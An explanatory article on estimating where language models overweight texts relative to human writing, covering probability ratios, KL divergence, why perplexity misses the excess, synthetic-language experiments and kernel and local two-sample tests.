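# Estimating where language models give text more probability than people do

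## What does it mean for a model to give a text more probability than people do?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the model on a large amount of human writing, so that it continues a passage roughly as a person would. But the model still produces some texts less often than people do and, since probabilities must sum to one, others more often. Researchers look for that excess with statistical tests on pairs of samples, classifiers that sort model text from human text, word counts, and detectors of AI writing. This excess matters to anyone who treats a model's output as a fair sample of what people would do.

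### Two distributions and their ratio

The human distribution P gives the probability that people, in a stated setting, produce each text. The model distribution Q gives the probability that a model, with a stated prompt and sampling method, produces each text. The ratio r = Q/P is how many times as often the model produces a text as people do. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) uses the logarithm of this ratio, log Q minus log P, which is positive where the model overestimates a text's probability and negative where it underestimates it. For a set of texts, the ratio is the set's total probability under Q divided by its total under P. A set whose ratio exceeds 1 is an overweighted region, and its excess mass is the total under Q minus the total under P.

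An invented example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose people reply to an email asking them to move a meeting, and their replies fall into five kinds: accepting (A), proposing another time (B), asking for the reason (C), refusing flatly (D), and citing a company rule that does not exist (E).

| Reply kind | P | Q | Ratio Q/P | Q − P | Term in KL(Q\|P) | Term in KL(P\|Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
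| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 | +0.10 | +0.1079 | −0.0925 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.05 | −0.0456 | +0.0547 |
| C | 0.0989 | 0.0389 | 0.39 | −0.06 | −0.0363 | +0.0923 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 101 | +0.01 | +0.0466 | −0.0005 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 0.073 | 0.054 |

The model overproduces both A and E. On A, the excess mass is ten percentage points, and the ratio is only 1.17 because people also accept most of the time. On E, the excess mass is one percentage point, but the model sends such replies 101 times as often as people do. This is a tail ratio, meaning the ratio on texts that people produce very rarely.

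The ratio also depends on how texts are grouped into kinds. Combining E with D gives a ratio of about 10. Combining E with C gives P = 0.099 and Q = 0.049, a ratio of about one half, which looks like a shortage even though the model still gives E a hundred times as much probability as people do.

Total variation distance is the largest excess mass that any region has. Here that region is A and E together, and the distance is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average log ratio, and it has two directions, depending on whose texts one averages over:

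KL(Q|P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)], an average over the model's texts

KL(P|Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)], an average over people's texts

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example gives about 0.073 nats for KL(Q|P) and 0.054 for KL(P|Q). *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) matches the two directions to two kinds of error. KL(Q|P) grows when the model gives high probability to text that people are unlikely to write, and KL(P|Q) grows when the model fails to produce text that people do write. Each is infinite if its first distribution gives any probability to a text that has zero probability under its second.

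None of these summary numbers determines the largest ratio. For example, if the total variation distance is 0.11 and the whole excess falls on one reply with a human probability of 0.0001, the model gives that reply a probability of 0.1101, which is 1,101 times as high.

### Existence, location and size

Whether an excess exists, where it lies, and how large it is are separate questions. A tool may answer one and leave the others open, and published results are easy to misread on this point. Existence is the weakest finding because P and Q both sum to one, so if they differ anywhere, the model must give some text more probability than people do. A test could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model's emails differ from human ones from A alone, without finding E. A tool can also locate an excess without measuring its size. Someone who reads the model's replies might pick out the invented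 company rules as odd but have no idea whether people write such a thing one time in a thousand or one time in a million.

The size of the ratio between model and human probability matters for a quantilizer, a system that ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for the top tenth. If the designer wants human behaviour as the base but has to use a model of it, a harmful kind of reply with a ratio of 101 is already 101 times too common before selection, and the bound limits only the further increase that selection causes.

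### Which people, and which settings of the model

The probability of a text among people is undefined until we specify which people. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses the broadest definition, in which P is the distribution of passages drawn at random from all the text produced in a language. Under that definition, a probable text is typical, but need not be correct or even grammatical. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) defines its reference distribution more narrowly, conditional on a context such as the dialogue so far. Experts may supply this distribution, and it need not match the text on which the model trained. A model might give a text 101 times the probability that office workers in general give it, but only 5 times the probability that people who dislike meetings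 give it.

The result also depends on when the human text was written. Usage changes over time, and people who write with a model's help bring P closer to Q, so a phrase that looks heavily overused compared with a 2015 corpus may look less so compared with current writing.

Q also needs a careful definition. Pillutla and colleagues define it as the result of combining a language model with a decoding algorithm, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into tokens. The simplest rule draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Most deployed systems alter the probabilities first. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

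These settings can change the answer. If each of the five replies is a single token, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the probability of E from 0.0101 to 0.0007 and its ratio from 101 to about 7. It also raises the probability of A to 0.84 and more than doubles the total variation distance, to 0.24. Top-p truncation at 0.95, applied instead of the temperature, keeps only A and B. It removes E, but it also removes C and D, which people do send, so KL(P|Q) is infinite.

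Those two values, 0.6 and 0.95, are the ones DeepSeek reports for its open-weight models, as Aboulalaâ notes. The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1.0. These three companies do not disclose the settings they use in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and several frontier models now reject any non-default setting.

The result also depends on whether we measure a pretrained or a post-trained model. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and please raters, which in the usual formulation multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Post-training therefore moves Q away from P on purpose, so an excess in a post-trained model is no evidence that the pretrained model had it.

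### What researchers can observe of each distribution

Anyone with access to a model can draw as many samples from Q as their budget allows. With the model's weights, they can also compute the exact probability of any text, even one that nobody has ever written, by multiplying its token probabilities.

Closed models make this harder. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position, depending on the provider. A rare token will often be missing from such a list. The trend is towards less access. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned log probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but not from 3.0 Pro on, and that Anthropic's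 Claude has never returned them. For closed models, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests approximating probabilities by repeated sampling instead. This costs more but works tolerably for a broad kind of reply, since ten thousand emails from the example model would contain about 101 of kind E.

A sample of ten thousand emails from people would contain about one such email on average, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none. Nobody can calculate P from a formula or draw new samples from it on demand. We have only a finite collection of texts that people happened to write.

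The situation is worse for single texts. LeBrun and colleagues give two strings that have presumably never occurred in any sample of English: a grammatical sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke, and a jumble of half-words. Everyone would agree that the first is far more probable, but a count gives zero for both. A somewhat bigger corpus would not solve this. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, so almost every long text is new. In practice, researchers can estimate ratios for kinds of text, or for features such as a word, but hardly ever for a particular paragraph.

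Human ratings can partly substitute for the human probability of a sentence, which Hashimoto and colleagues call "unattainable". They ask twenty crowdworkers to score how typical a sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5, and use the average in place of log P. On short Reddit comments, the average rating correlated strongly (0.92) with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency. But this check used sentences frequent enough to count, and a five-point scale has little room at the bottom to separate a probability of one in ten thousand from one in ten million, a distinction that tail ratios depend on.

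### Why perplexity misses the excess

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token of human-written text it did not train on. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training lowers the same average on the training text. That average equals the entropy of human text plus KL(P|Q). The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the average lowers KL(P|Q).

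KL(P|Q) is an average over texts that people wrote. People send E once in ten thousand replies, so E has a weight of 0.0001. Its term is −0.0005, which makes the model look very slightly closer to people.

The excess does raise KL(P|Q) and perplexity indirectly, because probability given to E is taken from the other four kinds. If the surplus 0.01 were returned to them in proportion, KL(P|Q) would fall from 0.054 to 0.044, and perplexity per reply from 2.61 to 2.58. This effect depends on the excess mass and hardly at all on the ratio. If people had sent E only once in ten trillion replies, the ratio would be about 100 billion and KL(P|Q) would still be about 0.055, while KL(Q|P) would have risen from 0.07 to 0.28. Aboulalaâ writes that training places zero penalty on probability outside the human data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, write that it penalises such probability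 "only weakly", which is more exact.

We also can't work out the excess from perplexity. Suppose a second model gives the five kinds probabilities of 0.715, 0.25, 0.0339, 0.001 and 0.0001. It does not overproduce E, and its highest ratio for any kind is 1.19. Yet its perplexity is 2.611, slightly worse than the 2.607 of the model that sends E 101 times too often. Someone worried about invented company rules would therefore pick the wrong model if they chose by perplexity.

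Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) make a more extreme version of the argument in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They consider a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from noise the other 99%. The mixture gives every item at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its log-likelihood drops by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per item. Their items were images, where differences between models can be thousands of nats. For a text of a thousand tokens, the drop is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent even though 99% of the outputs are noise.

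Omissions have the opposite effect. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that if a perfect model loses the ability to produce a single sentence of the test set, its perplexity becomes infinite although it is still nearly perfect. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly shows that a few responses that the training data were too sparse to teach can dominate KL(P|Q), or make it infinite, while the model covers almost everything else well. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong.

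KL(Q|P) does respond to E, which supplies 0.047 of its 0.073 nats. But computing it requires log P for texts the model wrote, and nobody has those values. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a rough substitute. They mixed the ordinary training loss with one that gives extra weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia. Perplexity worsened from 29.2 to 36.7, while the MAUVE score, which runs up to 1 for text distributed exactly like human text, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

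Much of that jump seems to have come from text length, which affects the score. When the team compared fragments of equal length, ordinary and mixed training tied at 0.92 for the smallest model on Wikipedia text, and scored 0.90 and 0.93 on 300-token fragments of web text. Human raters also preferred the output of the mixed training. The effect is real but much smaller than the difference between the first pair of scores.

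## Where does the excess go when the true distribution is known?

Nobody can compute P for people, so LeBrun and colleagues use a language model, the target, in their place. They treat its output as an artificial language, train other models to imitate it, and compare the probabilities text by text. P is the probability under the target model and Q the probability under the learner, so their ratio can be computed exactly for any string of tokens.

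### Most texts are rare

The experiment concentrates on rare texts because language consists largely of them. Each has little probability, but together they carry much of the total. Statisticians speak of a large number of rare events when, at every practical sample size, the next item still has a real chance of being new. That chance is the missing mass, the total probability of everything the sample lacks. A standard estimate of it is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. LeBrun and colleagues calculated this estimate for OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that for runs of three or more tokens it was still substantial after ten million draws.

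More data reduces this problem slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, consider a language in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the chance of drawing a token that appeared exactly once in training shrinks roughly as m^(1/α − 1). They measured α as 1.5 for programming contest solutions, so a thousand times more data would cut that chance tenfold. For short stories α was 1.11, and the same increase would only halve it.

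### The artificial language

LeBrun and colleagues trained a target model with the GPT-2-medium architecture from random weights on 1.5 million OpenWebText sentences. They sampled from it at a temperature of 0.85 to bring its entropy closer to that of natural language. The output reads like slightly confused web prose. One sampled sentence is a warning against working "with claims in comics and film novels", and the target model gives it a probability of about 10^-26.

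The learners were versions of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with about as many parameters as GPT-2-small (110 million). Each learner trained on a million sequences from the target until its loss on held-out sequences stopped falling. The team then drew 500,000 new sequences from the target and calculated the error, log Q minus log P, for each. An error of −0.69 means the learner gives the sequence half its true probability, and an error of +4.6 means it gives the sequence a hundred times its true probability.

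### Genuine sequences receive too little probability

The learners underestimated the probability of most of the 500,000 sequences, and the shortfall was larger for rarer ones. LeBrun and colleagues found no matching overestimate among the common sequences.

Part of this result holds for any imperfect learner, because the average of log Q minus log P over texts drawn from P is exactly −KL(P|Q), which is negative whenever Q differs from P. But a learner can still overestimate most texts. In the email example the average is −0.054, yet the model overestimates kind A, which makes up 60% of human replies. The experiment is therefore informative because it shows that the learner underestimates most sequences, and underestimates rarer ones by more.

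The shortfall is a failure to generalise. GPT-2-medium's error on its training sequences, both rare and common, fell to roughly zero around the fifth pass through the data, but its error on new sequences never fell that low.

The team trained new learners on 30 million fresh sequences, in 60 successive batches of 500,000. The added data lowered GPT-2-medium's perplexity on the target's text from 25.4 to 21.6, but its error levelled off before reaching zero. GPT-2-large did barely better, with a perplexity of 21.3. Fine-tuning OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 models on the artificial language did not remove the shortfall either.

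Rare sequences also tend to be long, and small errors on each token add up. To test whether this explains the pattern, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by sequence length. Long sequences had larger errors than this predicts, so accumulation doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The team also varied the target's temperature from 0.70 to 1.15, training a new GPT-2-medium on each version. The errors were smaller when the target had higher entropy, at nearly every level of probability. Perplexity was lower for the learner of the most predictable language (11.6) than for the learner of the least predictable one (290.7), even though the second learner matched its target better. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that neural language models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible texts, which causes less error when the true distribution is itself spread out.

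### Damaged sequences receive too much

Because Q sums to one, the ratio Q/P, without the logarithm, averages exactly 1 over texts drawn from P. If the ratio is below 1 for most of these texts, it must be well above 1 for others. The texts with high ratios may be so rare under P that half a million samples contain hardly any, so LeBrun and colleagues had to construct candidates.

They applied one random edit to each of the 500,000 test sequences: swapping two tokens, deleting a token, inserting a random token from the vocabulary, or replacing a token with a random one. They repeated this until each sequence had been edited 30 times, keeping the version after every edit. This produced 15 million sequences, which generally became more ill-formed with each edit. They scored each one under the target and under the GPT-2-medium learner trained on 30 million sequences.

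The learner still gave lightly edited sequences too little probability, but as the number of edits grew, its estimates became about right and then much too high. It also overestimated strings of randomly chosen tokens, which averaged about ten tokens in length. Rarity alone does not explain the change, because among sequences to which the target gave the same low probability, the learner underestimated the genuine ones and overestimated the heavily edited ones.

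A likely reason is that the two kinds of text are improbable in different ways. Suppose a genuine sentence has 40 tokens, each with a true probability of 0.1, and a damaged sentence has four misplaced tokens, each with a true probability of 10^-10, and its other tokens are almost certain. Both sentences have a probability of about 10^-40. If the learner gives each ordinary token 0.09 and each misplaced token 10^-8, it underestimates the genuine sentence by a factor of about 70 and overestimates the damaged one by a factor of a hundred million. A few million training sequences contain almost no information about whether a token's probability is 10^-8 or 10^-10.

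The learner also overestimated most random strings when LeBrun and colleagues used a pretrained GPT-2-medium as the target, fine-tuned on OpenWebText and sampled at a temperature of 1. This suggests that the temperature of 0.85 alone did not create the effect, though it does make the target's least likely tokens even less likely.

The experiment shows that an excess exists and identifies one kind of text where it lies, but it does not show how large the excess mass is. The 15 million sequences came from the team's editing procedure, and the learner itself may produce such text often or almost never. If each sequence had an excess of 10^-40, even a hundred million of them would have a negligible total. But with a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens, a single 20-token sentence has more than a million variants that differ in one token, so tiny excesses could add up.

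LeBrun and colleagues could have estimated the total excess, which equals the total variation distance, by averaging 1 − Q/P over the genuine sequences and counting zero wherever the learner overestimates. In the email example, this calculation gives the correct value, 0.11. They instead report the learner's errors as curves of average log ratios.

### Repeats with other artificial languages

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. They used a small LSTM trained on image captions as the target, and trained a learner of the same design on only 10,000 of the target's sequences. They damaged text by repeating tokens, deleting the last token or substituting random ones. They found the same pattern, and the largest overestimate grew with the length of the text.

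Ji and colleagues also scored 20,000 of the learner's outputs under the target, which comes closer to measuring the excess a user would see. The target's perplexity was 31.6 on these outputs and 26.9 on those of a second learner, whose training loss gave less weight to tokens that the learner assigned low probability. But the two learners had nearly the same perplexity on the target's text, 22.6 and 22.4.

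They attribute the excess to standard training, which minimises KL(P|Q). That can only be part of the explanation, because a learner with unlimited data and capacity would match P exactly by minimising the same loss. The benefit of the alternative loss also nearly vanished in a larger test. With GPT-2-medium as the target and 400,000 training sequences, the target's perplexity on the learners' outputs was 138.4 with standard training and 137.6 with the alternative loss.

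LeBrun and colleagues had called for targets with more explicit structure than a neural network has. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, built such a target, a probabilistic grammar with 2.5 million rules, derived from half a million sentences from books. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 7.5 million sentences from this grammar. Its perplexity was 192.8, compared with 183.1 for a perfect model, a gap of about 0.05 nats per token. At that rate, the model gives a genuine sentence of average length, about 13 tokens, roughly half its true probability (as a geometric mean). Both perplexities were calculated from only 1,100 token probabilities, and the paper did not test ill-formed text.

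Later studies use simpler languages and mostly measure how well a learner covers the true distribution. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) generates random languages in which each symbol depends only on the few before it. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) uses random automata, which emit symbols while moving between a few states. Both measure KL(P|Q), so their results reveal little about the excess.

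Two other papers examine where the errors occur. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on known grammars make errors after very deeply nested openings, which the grammars rarely produce. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) splits KL(P|Q) into contributions from each state and symbol, because a learner can fail badly on one transition and still have a low total divergence. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on damaged text with a larger model between 2024 and 2026.

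### What carries over to current models

The learners in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how large a 2026 model's errors would be. The target was also unusually easy to imitate. As LeBrun and colleagues note, it belonged to the same class of models as most of the learners, and its language probably had less structure than a natural one. The target also imitated human text imperfectly and presumably gave gibberish more probability than people do. If so, the learner's probability ratio for gibberish would be even higher relative to people than relative to the target.

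Cao and colleagues tested larger models on real text, using pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Wikipedia articles, stories and code. For each model, they compared the average −log Q per token on the model's own continuations with the average on human text. The model's continuations had the higher average, and the gap widened with continuation length. Texts to which the model assigns low probability therefore make up a larger share of its output than of human writing, which makes them an overweighted region. This conclusion requires only samples from P.

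Model size made little difference for prose. The gap was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at a power of −0.1, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the frequencies in their public training data. In a sample of contexts chosen to cover many lengths and frequencies, the model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly for 20% of the contexts. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the fit tended to be worse where the next token was harder to predict (entropy and total variation distance had a correlation of 0.81 in the largest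 model).

This need not contradict the finding that high-entropy languages are easier to imitate, because Izzo compares single tokens in different contexts of one corpus, while LeBrun and colleagues compare whole sequences across different languages. The two also agree on the direction of the error. In all four of the frequent, badly fitted contexts that Izzo lists, the next token has higher entropy in the model than in the data. One of these contexts is a fragment of Java code that occurs 14,151 times, where the entropy is 5.7 nats in the data and 6.9 in the model.

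Users of deployed models rarely see this kind of excess, because lower temperatures, truncation and post-training all suppress improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning reduce output entropy but raise the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy fell below the loss. The argument above then applies in reverse, so the overweighted region consists of texts the model rates as highly probable.

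Random edits also reveal only one kind of error. Shuffling tokens will almost never produce a fluent email that cites a nonexistent company rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses an idealised learner whose excess probability is all on fluent errors like this. The learner reproduces the true distribution on every question whose answer it saw in training. On other questions, it declines to answer exactly as often as it should, and otherwise picks at random from a set of candidate answers. All of its excess falls on the wrong answers in that set. The true distribution gives those answers zero probability, so the ratio of the learner's probability to the true probability is infinite.

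## Can a statistical test show where model text and human text differ?

Without a computable target like the one LeBrun and colleagues used, researchers have only two samples of text, one from Q and one from P. A two-sample test measures how unlikely the differences between the samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Classical tests show only that a difference exists, while newer ones are designed to show where it is.

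### Testing by shuffling labels

The most general procedure is a permutation test. Suppose we have 1,000 replies from the email model in the earlier example and 1,000 from people.

1. Choose a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples differ more. Here it is the difference in the share of accepting replies, 70% against 60%, or ten percentage points.
2. Pool the 2,000 replies and deal them at random into two new piles of 1,000, ignoring who wrote them.
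3. Compute the statistic for the new piles.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If P and Q are equal, the labels "model" and "person" carry no information, so the real difference comes from the same distribution as the shuffled ones. If b of B shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The tester rejects equality when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, which caps the rate of false alarms. In the example, the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so almost no shuffle would produce a difference of ten points.

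*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles to test whether people's edits to a model's draft bring it closer to their own style, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

The procedure requires no assumption about the shape of P or Q, but the texts must be independent. If 50 people wrote the 1,000 human replies, shuffling individual replies overstates the evidence.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. With 100 replies from each side instead of 1,000, the test above would detect the ten-point difference only about a third of the time.

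### Maximum mean discrepancy and its witness function

Counting acceptances works only if someone already suspects that acceptances differ. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, proposed a statistic that makes a much broader comparison, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel k(s, t), a function that scores how similar two texts are. With x and x′ drawn from the model, and y and y′ from people,

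MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for an average over random draws. The formula adds the average similarity of two model texts to that of two human texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity of one text from each side. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the result is zero.

The simplest kernel scores 1 for two replies of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two of the example model's replies match 55.4% of the time, two human replies match 46.0% of the time, and a model reply and a human reply match 49.9% of the time, so MMD² is about 0.016. A permutation test then shows whether an estimate of that size could arise by chance.

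The name comes from an equivalent definition. Among all functions that satisfy a smoothness limit set by the kernel, MMD finds the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. That function is the witness function, and up to a constant factor it is

w(t) = E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)]

or the average similarity of t to model texts minus its average similarity to human texts. A positive value means that model texts dominate in the neighbourhood of t, and a negative value that human texts do. MMD therefore offers a location as well as a verdict.

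Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used the witness function to find what image models overproduce. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative neural network, on handwritten digits and compared 3,000 of its digits with real ones. For every digit, the test rejected the hypothesis that the generated and real images had the same distribution (p below 0.001). They looked at the images nearest the witness function's peaks. Samples from 1,500 separately trained networks showed a consistent fault: the networks sometimes drew the wrong digit, such as a 0 when the label called for a 7. A deeper network made few such mistakes but produced "ghosted" digits, with strokes that faded in and out. Random samples from such networks look like digits, and Lloyd and Ghahramani note that systematic faults are hard to spot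 by eye.

The witness function measures a difference in probability, not a ratio. With the exact-match kernel it equals Q − P, which is +0.10 for accepting replies (A) and +0.01 for replies that cite an invented company rule (E). E contributes only 0.6% of MMD², although its ratio Q/P is 101 and A's is 1.17. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) shows more generally that, when the reference distribution is known, an item's witness value is proportional to the expected change in MMD² when that item replaces a random member of the sample. An ordinary item can contribute a lot to MMD² because the sample has too many like it, as with A, while a bizarre item may contribute almost nothing.

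Lloyd and Ghahramani demonstrate this with Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which include two outliers. They deliberately fitted a normal curve to the other 64 values and tested it against the full data. The p-value was about 0.5, even though the curve makes the outliers almost impossible. Here the data contained values that the model lacked, but MMD fails to detect a small excess of probability in the model for the same reason.

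### What each kernel can detect

Exact matching can in principle detect any difference, but it is nearly useless for whole texts because a small sample of long texts will contain no two that are identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared it with two other string kernels. One counts every substring that two texts share, which also detects any difference given enough data but takes a lot of computation. The other, based on Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, and was the most powerful of the three in their experiments.

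Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamming kernel's MMD can be zero when the distributions differ, because it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose people write "yes Monday" half the time and "no Friday" the other half, while a model writes "yes Friday" and "no Monday" equally often. People and the model never produce the same text, so the total variation distance is 1, but the Hamming MMD is zero.

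Embedding kernels use a neural network to convert each text into a vector, then compare the vectors. Unlike string kernels, they can give a high similarity to two differently worded refusals. But they cannot detect any difference that the embedding discards, and they can reverse the sign of the witness function by scoring different kinds of text as similar. If a kernel gives E and C (asking for the reason) a similarity of s and treats all other kinds as unrelated, the witness value at E is 0.01 − 0.06s. This is negative when s exceeds one sixth, which produces the same false shortage as counting E and C as one kind.

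The witness function is the difference between two smoothed density estimates, and Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that in high-dimensional spaces these estimates become too noisy for the function to be meaningful. They reduced their digits to two dimensions before computing it. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, and reducing them discards even more information.

One can also train the kernel to separate the samples, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) did for human and machine text in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. When the machine text came from several language models, the variance of the estimated MMD rose sharply and the test became unreliable. They stabilised the test by leaving the similarity between machine texts out of the training objective, so that training no longer pushed the kernel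 to make different models' output look alike.

### Comparing models with models, and models with people

The clearest measurements of power for such tests come from comparisons between models. Gao and colleagues asked whether companies that serve open-weight models serve the published version. In their main simulations, they used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, and drew an average of ten completions of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With these 250 completions per model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a level of 0.05. The altered models carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) or stored their weights at lower numerical precision. Power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

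The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, for less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11.

These results do not carry over directly to human text. Gao and colleagues could draw fresh samples from the reference model, so they simulated 1,000 times how the test behaves when the two distributions are equal. A tester comparing a model with people has to shuffle the existing sample instead, which can reduce the test's power. Their kernel poses a more serious problem. It gives two texts a similarity of zero unless they answer the same prompt, so the term that compares human texts with each other requires at least two human replies to each prompt. Ordinary collections of writing rarely contain those.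 A tester can drop the requirement and pool all texts, but then a difference in topics also counts as a difference between model and people.

Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, avoid part of this problem by pairing texts. They collected customer reviews from an accommodation booking site, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each one, and then had it paraphrase its own paraphrases. They reasoned that if the model wrote as people do, the gap between reviews and first paraphrases should resemble the gap between first and second paraphrases. They compared the gaps in embedding space and concluded that the model's text remained distinct from human text. However, the study included no paraphrases written by people. A person might also change someone else's review more than a model changes its own wording, which weakens the result as evidence about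 models. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

*A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) checks whether two collections of text have equal entropy, not whether they have equal distributions. It trains a small language model on part of both collections and compares the average log probability the model gives to the remaining documents in each. In one set of simulations with artificial text, this test detected the smallest difference 36% to 62% of the time, depending on the settings, while MMD detected it 7% to 15% of the time. But a model that accepted 30% of meeting changes and proposed another time in 60%, the reverse of what people do, would pass the test because its entropy would be the same as theirs.

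### Testing one neighbourhood at a time

A global test gives one result for the whole distribution. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a test does not show where or how the samples differ. Local tests give a separate result for each region.

Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, label each text 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if a person did. They then fit a regression that uses the text's features, such as its length, words or embedding, to predict m(x), the probability that a text with features x is the model's. If model text and human text have the same distribution, m(x) equals the base rate everywhere, which is 0.5 for samples of equal size. The local statistic is the squared difference between m(x) and the base rate. To get p-values, they shuffle the labels, refit the regression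 and recompute the statistic at each test point.

The five reply kinds show how this differs from MMD. The last column is the value that m(x) would take with unlimited data.

| Reply kind | Expected count in 1,000 model replies | Expected count in 1,000 human replies | Witness value (exact match) | Share of MMD² | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 600 | +0.10 | 62% | 0.54 |
| B | 250 | 300 | −0.05 | 15% | 0.45 |
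| C | 38.9 | 98.9 | −0.06 | 22% | 0.28 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| E | 10.1 | 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.6% | 0.99 |

By this measure E departs furthest from the base rate, whereas MMD hardly detects it. But because m(x) cannot exceed 1, the local statistic barely grows once the ratio is large. When the ratio rises from 101 to a million, m(x) rises from 0.99 to 0.999999 and the statistic only from 0.24 to 0.25. Kim and colleagues chose a bounded quantity on purpose. They could convert m(x) into a ratio, but they avoid this because the ratio is highly sensitive to the tails of the distributions and is undefined where m(x) is 1.

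Freeman, Kim and Lee (2017), in *Local Two-Sample Testing*, had already tried the approach on galaxies. They described each galaxy by seven measurements of its shape and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to distinguish high-mass from low-mass galaxies. Of 700 test galaxies, 108 lay in regions where high-mass galaxies were significantly more common, and 169 in regions where low-mass galaxies were. A galaxy in one of these regions could still belong to the less common class. Similarly, a local test of text identifies a kind of writing that the model overproduces, and people may well have written some of the texts it flags.

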